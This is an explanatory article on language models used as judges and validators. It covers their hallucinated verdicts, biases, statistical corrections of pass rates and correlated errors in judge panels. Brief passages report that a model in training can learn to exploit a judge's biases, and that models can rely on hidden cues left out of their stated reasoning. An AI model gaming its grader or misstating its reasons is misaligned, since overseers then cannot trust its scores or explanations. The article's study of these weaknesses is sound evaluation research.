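# Hallucination in language models used as judges and validators, and human verification of automated grading

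## Language models as graders and gatekeepers, and how they hallucinate in that role

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Developers, teachers and researchers use LLMs as judges, which score, rank or criticise work made by people or other models. An LLM judge might mark a student's program, compare two chatbot replies, check a summary of a patient's record, or decide whether new code meets its requirements. The judge acts as a validator when its verdict decides whether a system accepts or rejects an output.

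Language models sometimes hallucinate, which roughly means that they state plausible falsehoods, and they also do this when acting as judges. A judge can pass a fabricated claim, object to a line that isn't in the work, or reach the right verdict for an invalid reason.

### What a judge receives and returns

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) describes judging with a formula from an earlier survey. The judge model takes the type of evaluation, the criteria, the item to assess and, optionally, reference material such as an example of a good answer. It can return a result (a score, ranking or label), an explanation of that result, and suggestions for improving the item. Developers usually write the criteria as a rubric, a list of what to look for and how to score it.

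In a typical case, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, asked LLMs to check comments that other LLMs had written on faulty programs by high-school students. Each validator received the exercise, the student's program, a corrected version, the comments and the test results. It had to return a structured record with a short analysis of each comment and a one-word verdict, valid or invalid, for a script to collect. The researchers had no verdict to count for about 9.7% of the comments because the record had missing or mismatched fields.

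Some judge models score one item at a time, and others compare two items and name the better one or declare a tie. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, point out that comparison scales poorly, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of competitors. Scoring items singly takes fewer judgments but may miss small differences, and the scores tend to shift when the judge model changes. Either kind of judge can also be given a reference answer.

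A validator accepts or rejects an output. Its designers can break that decision into smaller ones. In *LexAgentHallu* (2026), a test of AI systems that do legal work, the judge answers yes or no for each possible error and marks the faulty passage. A judge may also write a critique that lists faults and sometimes proposes repairs. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) prompted models to give a verdict on a program, then an explanation, then a corrected program.

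*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes generative judges, which write out an assessment, from discriminative judges, which output a single number. A person checking a discriminative judge has only that number to examine, with no reasons given for it.

### Why judges spread

Human grading is slow and expensive. Jain and colleagues estimate that labelling the comments of five models took 200 person-hours. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a testing tool from the research organisation RAND, cites studies in which a simple automated grader was orders of magnitude faster and cheaper than non-expert human graders.

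Early evidence that models' judgments agreed with people's also encouraged the practice. In 2023 Zheng and colleagues built MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions, and collected answers from six models. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared the answers. With ties left out, GPT-4 agreed with the human raters 85% of the time, and the human raters agreed with one another 81% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With ties counted, the figures fell to 66% and 63%, where guessing would give 33%.

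"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" is the origin of the claim that LLM judges reach "over 80% agreement" with people. The figure measures agreement on preferences between chatbot replies, many of them visibly different in quality, so it is weak evidence of whether a judge can find a factual error. In a small test on mathematics questions in the same paper, GPT-4 called an incorrect answer correct in 14 of 20 trials. It also misjudged an elementary problem that it could solve when asked separately. The failures fell to 3 of 20 when the researchers had GPT-4 work out its own answer first and then gave it that answer as a reference.

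Adoption grew before such questions were settled. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviews 134 studies, of which 7 are from 2024, 81 from 2025 and 46 from the first two months of 2026.

### Hallucination in answers and in verdicts

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses "hallucination", for a model that generates answers, to mean a plausible but incorrect statement that the model produces instead of admitting uncertainty. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) gives references to non-existent articles as an example. *The Case for Repeatable, Open, and Expert-Grounded Hallucination Benchmarks* (2025) notes that the field has no single working definition and proposes one that covers any statement, made without qualification, that a competent human expert judges incoherent, factually incorrect or unverified.

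Unlike a generator, which mostly makes claims about the world, a judge makes claims about a particular piece of work in its prompt, so readers can often check its claims against that work. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* uses the term "evaluation hallucination" for judges that misdescribe a response, fabricate flaws in it or change the task. In one case from the review, a prototype judge built on GPT-4o was supposed to assess a matching task in clinical trial design, but it altered the problem and "solved" the altered version.

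Accepting work without comment can also be a hallucination. When a judge passes a fabricated citation, its verdict is a plausible but false statement about the work, even though the judge invented nothing itself.

### Four errors on one student program

Jain and colleagues include a short program in their instructions to validators. The exercise supplies two variables, x and y, and asks the student to exchange their values. The student wrote:

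```
x = "newy"
y = "newx"
x, y = x, y
print(x)
print(y)
```

The first two lines overwrite the values the exercise supplied, and the third assigns each variable its own value. Both tests fail. According to the feedback, the student doesn't need to assign new strings, and `x, y = y, x` is enough. The corrected program consists of that line and the two print lines. Suppose a judge now assesses both versions.

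| Error | Definition | The judge's verdict and comment | What the program shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed fault | An error or fabrication in the work that the judge accepts | Accepts the student's version: "Line 3 exchanges the values." | Line 3 changes nothing |
| False alarm | A fault that the judge reports although the work does not have it | Rejects the corrected version: "Line 1 overwrites x before y can receive its value." | Python reads both values before it assigns either |
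| Invented fault | A false alarm that rests on content absent from the work | Rejects the corrected version: "The loop on line 4 never ends." | There are three lines and no loop |
| Unsupported rationale | A stated reason that the work does not bear out, even where the verdict is right | Accepts the corrected version: "It keeps the old value of x in a temporary variable." | The program is correct but has no such variable |

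The errors can occur together. If the judge rejected the student's original version because of an endless loop, the verdict would be right, but the fault would be invented and the rationale unsupported.

Missed faults are hard to notice because nobody has a reason to recheck what a judge has accepted. *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026) tested commentary on chess games, using GPT-5.4 with software tools as the judge. Expert annotators agreed with 83–94% of its rejections but only 14–57% of its acceptances, so its acceptance of a claim was weak evidence that the claim was true. Judges can also miss faults in polished work. According to *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a field report on evaluation failures, they over-reward tidy names, clean structure and helpful comments in code, and give too little weight to defects that appear only when the code runs. In one comparison, the judge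 gave 4 out of 5 and the human reviewer gave 2.

False alarms often come from a badly set standard. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026), on doctors' notes about patients, warns that a judge told to flag every unanchored statement will also flag legitimate medical inference. A judge can also add to the standard on its own. Jin and Chen sorted the reasons LLMs gave for rejecting correct programs, and their categories include requirements the task never stated and crashes for which the code gives no evidence.

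Contradictory inputs can have the same effect. In *Evaluating the Application of Large Language Models to Generate Feedback* (2024), the automatic tests expected values exact to the twelfth decimal digit, so they failed some correct student solutions over rounding. When GPT-4 received the correct code together with the failed tests, it described errors that did not exist.

In a study by Jain and colleagues, human experts labelled about 6,000 comments that six LLMs had written on faulty student programs, and found 453 invalid. Of these, 91 described invented faults, referring to code elements that the student's program did not contain, and the other 362 made incorrect suggestions. Incorrect suggestions take more thought to catch than invented faults, which a reader can spot with a glance at the program.

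Evaluating only a judge's verdicts misses unsupported rationales. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a request for advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100. Human experts preferred the second of two replies, partly because the first exceeded the limit and omitted the product's name. OpenAI's o3-mini also chose the second reply, but it cited the heading "Under 100 Characters", the emoji and the clear labels. It did not check the length, and its reasons matched none of the experts' four. The larger model o3 made the same choice and matched three of the experts' reasons.

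An LLM judge can give fluent reasons that fit its verdict even when the verdict is wrong by the human standard. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) showed people the rationales of LLM judges without the work being judged and asked which reply each rationale favoured. Where the judge had disagreed with the human verdict, readers could still identify its choice from 87% of the rationales.

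*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) reviews experiments in which models relied on a hidden cue and left it out of their written reasoning. A model's stated reason can therefore be true of the work without having influenced the verdict, and comparing the reason with the work will not reveal this.

### Bias and honest disagreement

Zhou and colleagues distinguish error from bias. A judge makes an error when it lacks the knowledge or reasoning to estimate the quality of the work. It shows bias when its verdict shifts systematically with something irrelevant to the task while the quality stays the same. In one of their examples, two replies compare 0.9 with 0.11. The correct reply states which number is greater, and the incorrect one cites an imaginary handbook, *Principles of Numeric Hierarchy*. A judge that prefers the incorrect reply because of the citation shows authority bias. Zhou and colleagues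 list twelve such biases, including preferences for longer replies, confident wording, attractive formatting and whatever the majority supposedly prefers.

Researchers test for a bias by changing an irrelevant feature and keeping everything else the same. When Mikhailov and colleagues reversed the order of two replies, their twelve language-model judges kept the same verdict in only 64.8% of cases on average. Ten of the twelve chose the longer reply more often than people did, and in nine of twelve pairings a judge favoured replies from its own model family.

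Bias can cause a judge to miss a fault, as it did when the judge was misled by the imaginary handbook. It can also affect the choice between two sound replies without the judge stating anything false.

Disagreement over a subjective standard is a separate matter. Researchers measure a judge against labels assigned by people, and people differ. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* describes a judge that matched at least one expert in 83% of cases but the majority of experts in only 51%. The standard can also vary between studies. Chehbouni and colleagues compared studies that used the same well-known collection of rated news summaries and found that the studies gave their LLM judges different definitions of "fluency", different scales, and in one case no definition.

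When a judge and a person differ on a matter of taste, such as whether a text sounds natural, it seems wrong to call the judge's verdict a hallucination. The label fits when the judge misdescribes the text, for example by reporting a loop in a program that has none.

### Why an error in this role matters more

An error by a language model acting as a judge can move another model up a ranking, lower a student's mark, block correct code or let a faulty product through to release. If the judge has a systematic weakness, the same error recurs across everything it grades. By comparison, an error by a model generating an answer spoils one answer, and the person who reads it may notice.

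Judges' errors matter even more in training, where developers use judges to reward models. Zhou and colleagues warn that a model can learn to exploit the judge's biases instead of improving its work. In the advertising example, a judge that rewards the heading "Under 100 Characters" would teach a model to write that heading however long the text below it is.

Often nobody reads the reasons a judge model gives for its label. In set-ups like that of Jain and colleagues, a script extracts only the label, so even an obviously absurd explanation has no effect on the outcome. A second model is also not necessarily an independent check. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* points out that a judge from the same family as the generator may share its gaps in knowledge, and so pass the errors that the family tends to make. In medicine, a mistaken pass creates false reassurance. Mistaken rejections also create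 work, since somebody has to investigate each one.

### Measuring and checking a judge

A judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of valid outputs that it accepts, and its true negative rate (TNR) is the share of invalid outputs that it rejects. Evaluating a judge requires both rates, because a judge that accepts everything has a perfect TPR and a TNR of zero, yet still looks accurate when most of the work is valid. Jin and Chen call the rejection of a correct program a "false negative", which can confuse readers because it is a false alarm from the reviewer's perspective.

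Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters after subtracting the agreement expected by chance. It can be much lower than raw agreement when one verdict dominates, as in a medical study with 80% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.59.

An LLM judge's verdicts can be checked in several ways before they lead to a decision. In a manual audit, people examine a chosen sample of the verdicts. In meta-verification, a person or a model checks whether the faults the judge reported exist and justify the score. A panel combines the verdicts of several LLM judges under a voting rule. Escalation sends selected cases to a person, such as those where the judges disagree or a mistake could harm a patient.

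## Statistical theory: how a judge's errors distort a score

Developers often summarise a judge's verdicts as a pass rate, the share of outputs it accepts. This rate depends on both the quality of the outputs and the judge's mistakes. If people have labelled some of the outputs, statisticians can estimate those mistakes and correct the pass rate for them. The correction works less well when the judge is weak, and the corrected rate can then be less informative than the human labels alone.

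### From true quality to observed pass rate

Suppose that a share g of the outputs is valid. The observed pass rate P adds the valid outputs that the judge accepts (a share TPR of them) to the invalid ones that it lets through (a share 1 − TNR):

P = g × TPR + (1 − g) × (1 − TNR)

Take 1,000 outputs with g = 92.5%, TPR = 96% and TNR = 25%, which are close to the rates Jain and colleagues measured for LLM judges of programming feedback. Rounded to whole outputs, the result is:

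| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 888 | 37 | 925 |
| Invalid | 56 | 19 | 75 |
| Total | 944 | 56 | 1,000 |

The judge accepts 56 of the 75 invalid outputs, and 37 of the 56 outputs it rejects, about two-thirds, are valid. Yet its pass rate of 94.4% is only about two points too high. It agrees with people on 91% of the outputs, while a judge that accepted everything would agree with them on 92.5%.

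Cohen's kappa shows the weakness better. If the judge and a person accepted outputs at these rates but independently of each other, they would still agree on 87.8% of them. Their actual agreement is only 2.9 points higher, out of a possible 12.2, so kappa is about 0.24.

A judge's errors can make the pass rate too high or too low. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the point at which the two kinds of mistake cancel out. For the judge in the example, that point is 94.9% valid outputs. The pass rate overstates the share of valid outputs for any model below that level and understates it for any model above. A model with 50% valid outputs would have a pass rate of 85.5%, so it would appear to trail the first model by 9 points instead of the true 42.5.

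The judge scales such differences by TPR + TNR − 1, which is 0.21 here. This quantity, called Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to validity.

A judge with a high agreement rate can still have a large bias. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge with agreement rate r can overstate or understate a model's score by as much as 1 − r. At 91% agreement, the error can reach nine points in either direction. Since the bias can run in opposite directions for two models, agreement alone would guarantee their order only if they were more than 18 points apart, and leading models often differ by a few points at most.

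### Inverting the formula

Solving the equation for g gives an estimate of the true share of valid outputs:

g = (P + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. Lee and colleagues apply it to LLM judges, estimating TPR and TNR from a calibration set of outputs that both people and the judge have labelled. The correction requires a judge that is better than chance, meaning J is above zero.

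With the exact rates from the example, the formula returns the correct 92.5%. But nobody knows the exact rates. If the developer believes TNR is 20%, the estimate falls to about 90%, and at 30% it rises to about 94%. Errors in TPR change the estimate more here, because TPR applies to 925 outputs and TNR to only 75. A TPR of 97% would give an estimate of 88%, 95% would give 97%, and 94% would give 102%, which is impossible.

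The estimate is so fragile because the formula divides by J. Any sampling error in the pass rate or in the two measured rates grows by a factor of 1/J, and the variance of the estimate by 1/J². With J = 0.21 these factors are about 5 and 23. Lee and colleagues give the variance as approximately

[P(1 − P)/n + g² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁ + (1 − g)² × TNR(1 − TNR)/m₀] / J²

where n is the number of outputs that only the judge has labelled, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of valid and invalid outputs in the calibration set. Running the judge on more outputs shrinks only the first term. A random calibration set of 200 outputs would contain about 15 invalid ones in the example, too few to measure TNR well. The 95% margin of error would be about ±15 points, however many outputs the judge labelled.

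The correction works much better with a good classifier. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses it to estimate how often reviewers make similar points, with a classifier that recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. This gives a J of 0.84, so dividing by it enlarges errors by only a fifth.

At the other extreme, *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automated judge that reported no defects in a batch of conversations with transaction agents, although human reviewers confirmed 23. When a judge passes everything, the formula puts the valid share at 100% or more, whatever the judge's measured error rates, so correcting the score cannot recover the missed defects.

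### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects the judge's pass rate without estimating TPR or TNR. The judge labels every output, and people label a random sample of them. On that sample, the researcher measures the difference between the judge's pass rate and the human one, then subtracts it from the judge's pass rate on the remaining outputs.

In the example, suppose that people label 200 random outputs and find 185 valid. The judge accepts 189 of the same 200, because it passes 11 invalid outputs and rejects 7 valid ones. The gap is 4 in 200, or 2 points, so the judge's 94.4% becomes 92.4%. The result is right on average for any pattern of judge errors, provided that the labelled part is random. (Ways to draw such a sample belong to the design of manual audits.)

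The PPI estimate is less sensitive to a single verdict than the inversion estimate. If the judge had passed one more of the 15 invalid outputs in the sample, the PPI estimate would fall by half a point, to 91.9%. The inversion estimate would fall from about 92% to about 89%, because the measured TNR would drop from 4 in 15 to 3 in 15.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that this advantage is general. When people label a random sample of the outputs under evaluation, and the sample is large, PPI has a smaller variance than the inversion for every imperfect judge that is better than chance. Their formulas give the following margins for the running example, with 200 human labels and a practically unlimited number of judge labels:

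| Method | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| Inversion (Rogan-Gladen) | ±15 points |
| Plain PPI | ±4.2 points |
| Human labels alone | ±3.7 points |
| Tuned PPI | ±3.5 points |

Plain PPI does worse here than ignoring the judge. The judge disagrees with people on about 9% of outputs, while only 7.5% are invalid, so the difference between the judge's labels and the human labels varies more than the human labels themselves. Tuned PPI (PPI++) solves this by weighting the judge's labels according to how closely they track the human ones. The weight is about 0.28 in this example. It would be zero for a useless judge, and the estimate would then be the average of the human labels.

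Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on real user votes comparing answers from Claude Opus 4 with answers from three other models. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 served as judges, and the researchers treated 10% of the votes, fewer than 50 per pair of models, as the available human labels. The 90% confidence intervals for Claude's win rate averaged 27 to 30 points wide with tuned PPI, 35 to 44 with plain PPI, and 76 to 96 with the inversion, which is wide enough to exclude few possible win rates. Intervals built on the judge's raw verdicts were narrow, but in several of the six combinations of judge and opponent they never contained the true win rate.

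Unlike PPI, the inversion can stay accurate when the share of valid outputs changes. Suppose a developer measures the judge on a batch with 92.5% valid outputs, then applies it to a new batch with only 50%. The judge passes 85.5% of the new batch. PPI subtracts the gap of about 2 points measured on the first batch and reports roughly 84%. The inversion gives exactly 50%, because TPR and TNR describe how the judge treats valid and invalid work and needn't change when the mix does. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, the inversion remained unbiased but PPI did not when the share of valid outputs ranged from 25% to 75% in the calibration set and stayed at 50% in the test set.

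This works only if the two rates stay the same, which is a strong assumption because faults in a new batch may be subtler as well as more common. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) allows a judge's error rates to vary between regions of the data, but someone still has to learn the rates in each region. Fresh labels from the batch under evaluation are safer where a developer can afford them.

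### Why comparing two models is harder

Labelling a fresh sample for every model is expensive, so a developer may prefer to measure the judge's rates once and reuse them. If the rates are the same for models A and B, most of the formula cancels, and the difference in quality is (P_B − P_A)/J.

If the judge's error rates differ between models, dividing by J magnifies the discrepancy. Suppose two models are equally good, with 92.5% valid outputs each, but the judge accepts 96% of valid outputs from one and 94% from the other, perhaps because of the second model's style. Their pass rates differ by less than 2 points, but applying the same correction to both turns this into a gap of nearly 9 points.

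Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a more extreme case among biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Gemma 3 12B answered 76.6% correctly and Qwen 2.5 7B answered 71.8%. The judge, Mistral Large, saw each model's reasoning without the final answer and had to decide whether it led to the correct one. It accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct responses but only 74.6% of Gemma's. (Some of these rejections may have been fair, if Gemma reached the right answer by bad reasoning, but they count as errors when the aim is to estimate accuracy.)

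Gemma's true lead over Qwen was 5 points, but raw pass rates put Qwen ahead by 12.7. The inversion, using error rates measured only on Qwen's responses, increased Qwen's apparent lead to 33 points, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 that excluded the true difference. Calibrating separately for each model gave an interval that included the true difference, but it ran from a Qwen lead of 64 points to a Gemma lead of 53. Tuned PPI with separate labels correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 15 points.

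Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, and the difference between the two values, before trusting a shared calibration. A small difference does not make the shared calibration safe. On mathematics questions the two models were practically tied, and J was uncertain enough that it could have been equal for both. The shared correction still gave Qwen a lead of about 9 points, with an interval that excluded zero. PPI does not avoid this problem, because Fiedler shows that it becomes identical to the inversion when two models share a calibration set.

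Raw scores can even reverse a ranking. Dorner and colleagues consider a judge that grades yes/no questions by comparing a model's answers with its own. Suppose every model under test correctly answers all the questions the judge gets right, plus some that the judge gets wrong. The judge marks those extra correct answers as wrong, so the best model gets the lowest score.

### How many human labels a judge can save

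PPI lets a developer combine a few human labels with many cheap judge labels. Dorner and colleagues derive a limit on how much the judge labels can help. When verdicts are accept-or-reject and the human-labeled items are chosen at random, no unbiased method can make n human labels worth more than n/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. This limit holds even with unlimited judge labels, and tuned PPI reaches it.

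In the running example ρ² is about 0.06, so the judge makes 200 human labels as informative as about 212. This saves a developer from labelling about a dozen outputs, which is far too few to replace most of the annotators.

The limit is especially tight when the judge is no better than the model it grades, which Dorner and colleagues define as a judge whose agreement with the human labels is no higher than the model's true score. They prove that ρ² then cannot exceed one half, so the judge can at best double the value of the human labels. This is because such a judge makes at least as many mistakes as there are invalid outputs. A judge that caught all 75 invalid outputs in the example but also rejected 75 valid ones would be far better than the one above, but it would still multiply the value of the human labels by only 1.85.

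The condition is plausible for new frontier models, which may well be more capable than any available judge. In experiments on MT-Bench and on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, the factor stayed below two, often well below, in every case except one, where leading 2024 models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The factor was somewhat higher for judges that gave a probability instead of a yes or no, but it also stayed below two when they graded a stronger model.

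The limit rises from two to four if a judge makes only half as many mistakes as the model it grades. Savings can therefore be larger for tasks that are much easier to check than to perform, and for weak models that companies use because they are cheap. The limit also applies only to estimating an average score, so it is little guide to how useful a judge is for finding particular faults that a person can then confirm.

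Lee and colleagues compare using a fixed number of human labels to calibrate a judge for the inversion with using them to score the model directly. When the judge's TPR and TNR are equal, calibrating it can give the more precise estimate only if both rates exceed about 85% and the model's share of valid outputs is in the middle range. None of the seven judges they tested on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, met the condition, but GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier set of comparisons.

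### Why correlated errors limit panels

The mathematical case for using a panel of judges goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet. In 1785 he showed that the probability of a correct majority vote approaches 1 as the number of voters grows, provided that each voter is right more often than not and votes independently. LLM judges can violate both conditions.

The judge in the running example correctly rejects only 25% of invalid outputs. If three such judges made fully independent errors, a majority of them would reject an invalid output 16% of the time. With nine judges, the rate would fall to 5%, because majority voting reinforces the most common verdict and these judges usually accept invalid outputs.

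Independence is also rare. If the errors of k equally accurate judges have an average correlation of φ, their votes carry about as much information as

k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

independent votes. This number can never exceed 1/φ, however large the panel. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured φ for nine models from seven developers. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the standard was the majority view of 100 people on each item. The average correlation was 0.39, which makes nine judges worth 2.2 independent votes and an unlimited number worth 2.6.

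The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single model on 71.8%. A majority of independent judges of the same quality would have been right on about 94%. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those. If their errors were independent, that rate would be about 0.02%, so a unanimous panel is much weaker evidence than it appears.

Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of the judges' shared "errors" may be reasonable minority readings. But ambiguity can't explain the whole result, because the nine judges were still worth only 2.7 votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people gave the same answer. The figure may not carry over to code review or long essays, where judges can err in more ways and may err differently.

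Choosing models from different companies helped little. The average correlation was 0.39 between models from different developers and 0.44 between models from the same developer, and the most strongly correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason before answering raised the correlation. Established methods for weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and an ideal panel of independent judges, even with access to correct answers.

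Other papers also find that models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more strongly correlated among accurate models, so using better judges may not make their errors more independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found shared errors even between LLM judges and a different kind of automated judge. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), which tests models on legal questions rather than as judges, models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

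*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) calculates that, for agents with 80% accuracy and the range of correlations it measured, between 21% and 90% of a single agent's error would remain even in a panel of unlimited size. How much remains depends on the source of the correlation. According to a theorem in *Odds Law* (2026), majority voting still converges on the truth if shared influences never make the typical voter worse than chance, though correlation slows the convergence. Some error remains at any panel size when some items mislead most of the panel at once.

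*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that any positive correlation creates a floor, but it assumes that the shared influence follows a bell curve, so some items are always misleading enough to create one. This assumption seems more realistic for LLM judges, because a polished fabrication that fools one of them is likely to fool the others.

### Reliability and validity

Repeating a measurement or adding judges can reduce random error, but not an error that recurs every time. Following measurement theory in the social sciences, Chehbouni and colleagues use this distinction to separate reliability from validity. A judge is reliable if it gives consistent results when it repeats an assessment, and valid if its scores reflect the quality researchers want to measure. A judge that accepts everything is perfectly reliable because its verdict is always the same, but its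 J is zero.

The corrections above only partly address validity because they treat human labels as the truth. If the experts in the running example noticed only 50 of the 75 invalid outputs, they would put the share of valid outputs at 95%. As the number of labels grew, a corrected score would approach 95%, and its confidence interval would narrow around that wrong value. Chehbouni and colleagues point to a review of twenty years of human evaluation of generated text, which found that evaluations shared no definitions of the criteria and often gave annotators vague instructions.

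High agreement with sound labels can also mislead. Researchers mostly validate LLM judges by showing that their scores correlate with human ones, which Chehbouni and colleagues call convergent validity. But two scores can correlate because they reflect different properties that happen to occur together. If the correct answers in a calibration set are also the well-written ones, a judge that responds only to good writing will have a high TPR and a high TNR. Chehbouni and colleagues cite evidence that LLM judges confuse criteria, such as fluency and relevance. Such a judge would fail on fluent fabrications, but the developer couldn't tell this from its measured rates unless the calibration set contained some.

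## Benchmarks and controlled tests: do judges catch false answers?

To correct a pass rate, a developer has to know how often the judge accepts invalid work. Researchers measure this with benchmarks, which are fixed collections of items with trusted labels. They also run controlled tests, changing one feature of an item to see whether the verdict changes as it should. LLM judges do well on many of these tests, especially when they have a correct answer to compare with. They do much worse when they must recognize without help that a single plausible piece of work is wrong.

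### How closely judges agree with people

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports about 541,000 judgments, collected in March and April 2026 from 21 judge models on three benchmarks. In MT-Bench, people chose between chatbot replies. JudgeBench has 350 pairs of answers in mathematics, coding and other subjects, labelled for objective correctness. RewardBench has 2,981 pairs of a preferred and a rejected reply. The table shows six of the judges.

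| Judge | MT-Bench: raw agreement | MT-Bench: kappa | JudgeBench: raw agreement | JudgeBench: kappa | RewardBench: kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 0.51 | 96% | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85% | 0.49 | 96% | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 0.47 | 66% | 0.28 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.4 | 84% | 0.46 | 81% | 0.61 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 83% | 0.45 | 67% | 0.31 | 0.75 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 80% | 0.39 | 66% | 0.27 | 0.68 |

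On MT-Bench, raw agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points for every judge. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, but chance alone would not produce one so large. If the judge and the person agreed by chance one time in three, 85% agreement would mean a kappa of about 0.78. The raw figure leaves out pairs that people called a tie, while the kappa seems to include them. With ties counted, Zheng and colleagues found 66% agreement, which does give a kappa of about 0.49 by the same calculation. Much of the gap therefore probably comes from pairs where the judge or the person called a tie and the other named a winner.

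Which judge looks best also depends on the benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 by kappa on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 rose from 17th to fifth. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 stayed in the top four on all three benchmarks. The MT-Bench kappas all lie between 0.38 and 0.51, so small differences move a judge several places, whereas the JudgeBench kappas range from 0.27 to 0.88. A developer who picked a judge for its MT-Bench score could easily choose one that is barely better than guessing at telling a correct answer from an incorrect one.

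Agreement also depends on the systems being compared. Researchers usually validate judges on systems of very different quality, but a developer typically wants to know whether a new version is slightly better than the last. *The Progress Illusion* (Xu, Gaur and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on systems that were close in ability and found that all the judges had low correlations with human judgments. Judges that compared every system with one fixed reference model ranked systems well only within a certain range of ability, even when their overall correlation with human judgments was high.

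Agreement between LLM judges does not show that they agree with people. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026) argues that judges can agree because they prefer the same surface features, and that a shared rubric can artificially raise their agreement.

### Where judges do well

Judges perform best when they compare an answer with a known correct one. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) tested 54 models as judges on 1,994 answers to questions about encyclopedia articles, technical manuals, company documents and similar sources. Three trained annotators and the models scored each answer against a reference, giving 1 if it fully covered the question, 0.5 if it partly did, and 0 if it failed or contradicted the facts.

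Han and colleagues first required a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score, and 36 models passed. A high correlation can hide a consistent bias, because lowering every score by the same amount leaves the correlation unchanged. So they also compared each model's kappa with the average kappa between pairs of human annotators, which was 0.801. Of the 27 models left in the top tier, 23 agreed with the annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with one another, and four agreed with them slightly more.

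The cut-off for the top tier is rough because it depends on a standard deviation computed from only three pairs of annotators, and a looser but conventional cut-off would have included 33 models. But many models clearly came close to human agreement on this task, including some small ones that anyone can download.

Mixtral 8x22B was among the best judges in the study, with a kappa of 0.81. On JudgeBench, Norman and colleagues ranked the same model last of 21, with a kappa of 0.27. The two benchmarks differ in several ways, including difficulty, but the reference answer probably explains much of the gap, because a judge without one has to work out the answer itself or find the flaw in the reasoning it is grading, rather than decide whether two texts match.

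Judges also compare well with some of the people they might replace. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues at RAND, 2026) measured how far other graders' scores were from experts' scores. Three administrative assistants graded 47 school essays, and three research assistants graded 48 answers about specialised biology. On the essays, the assistants' average error was about 16% of the scale, and GPT-4.1's was 3 points lower. On the biology answers, GPT-4.1's error was 1.5 points lower than the assistants', a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers estimate that GPT-4.1 used less than a thousandth as much time and money.

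Three people per task is a small sample, and an average error does not show whether a grader was too lenient or too harsh. The study is more informative about how to set up a judge. A plain rubric in a single prompt usually did as well as or better than more elaborate methods, such as having a model rewrite the rubric or splitting it into weighted sub-criteria. On HarmBench, a collection of requests for harmful content and models' replies, GPT-4.1's average error rose from 10% to 44% of the scale when it used a rewritten rubric.

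ROUGE, the usual automated alternative to an LLM judge, is often worse. It scores an answer by how many words and phrases the answer shares with a reference, so it can give a low score to a correct answer in different words and a high score to a false one that copies the reference with a single name changed. *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025), a study of tools that detect hallucinations, compared both methods with human labels. The LLM judge matched the labels much better, according to DAIR.AI's summary of the paper. When an LLM judge replaced ROUGE as the standard for evaluating the tools, the measured performance of one tool fell by as much as 46%.

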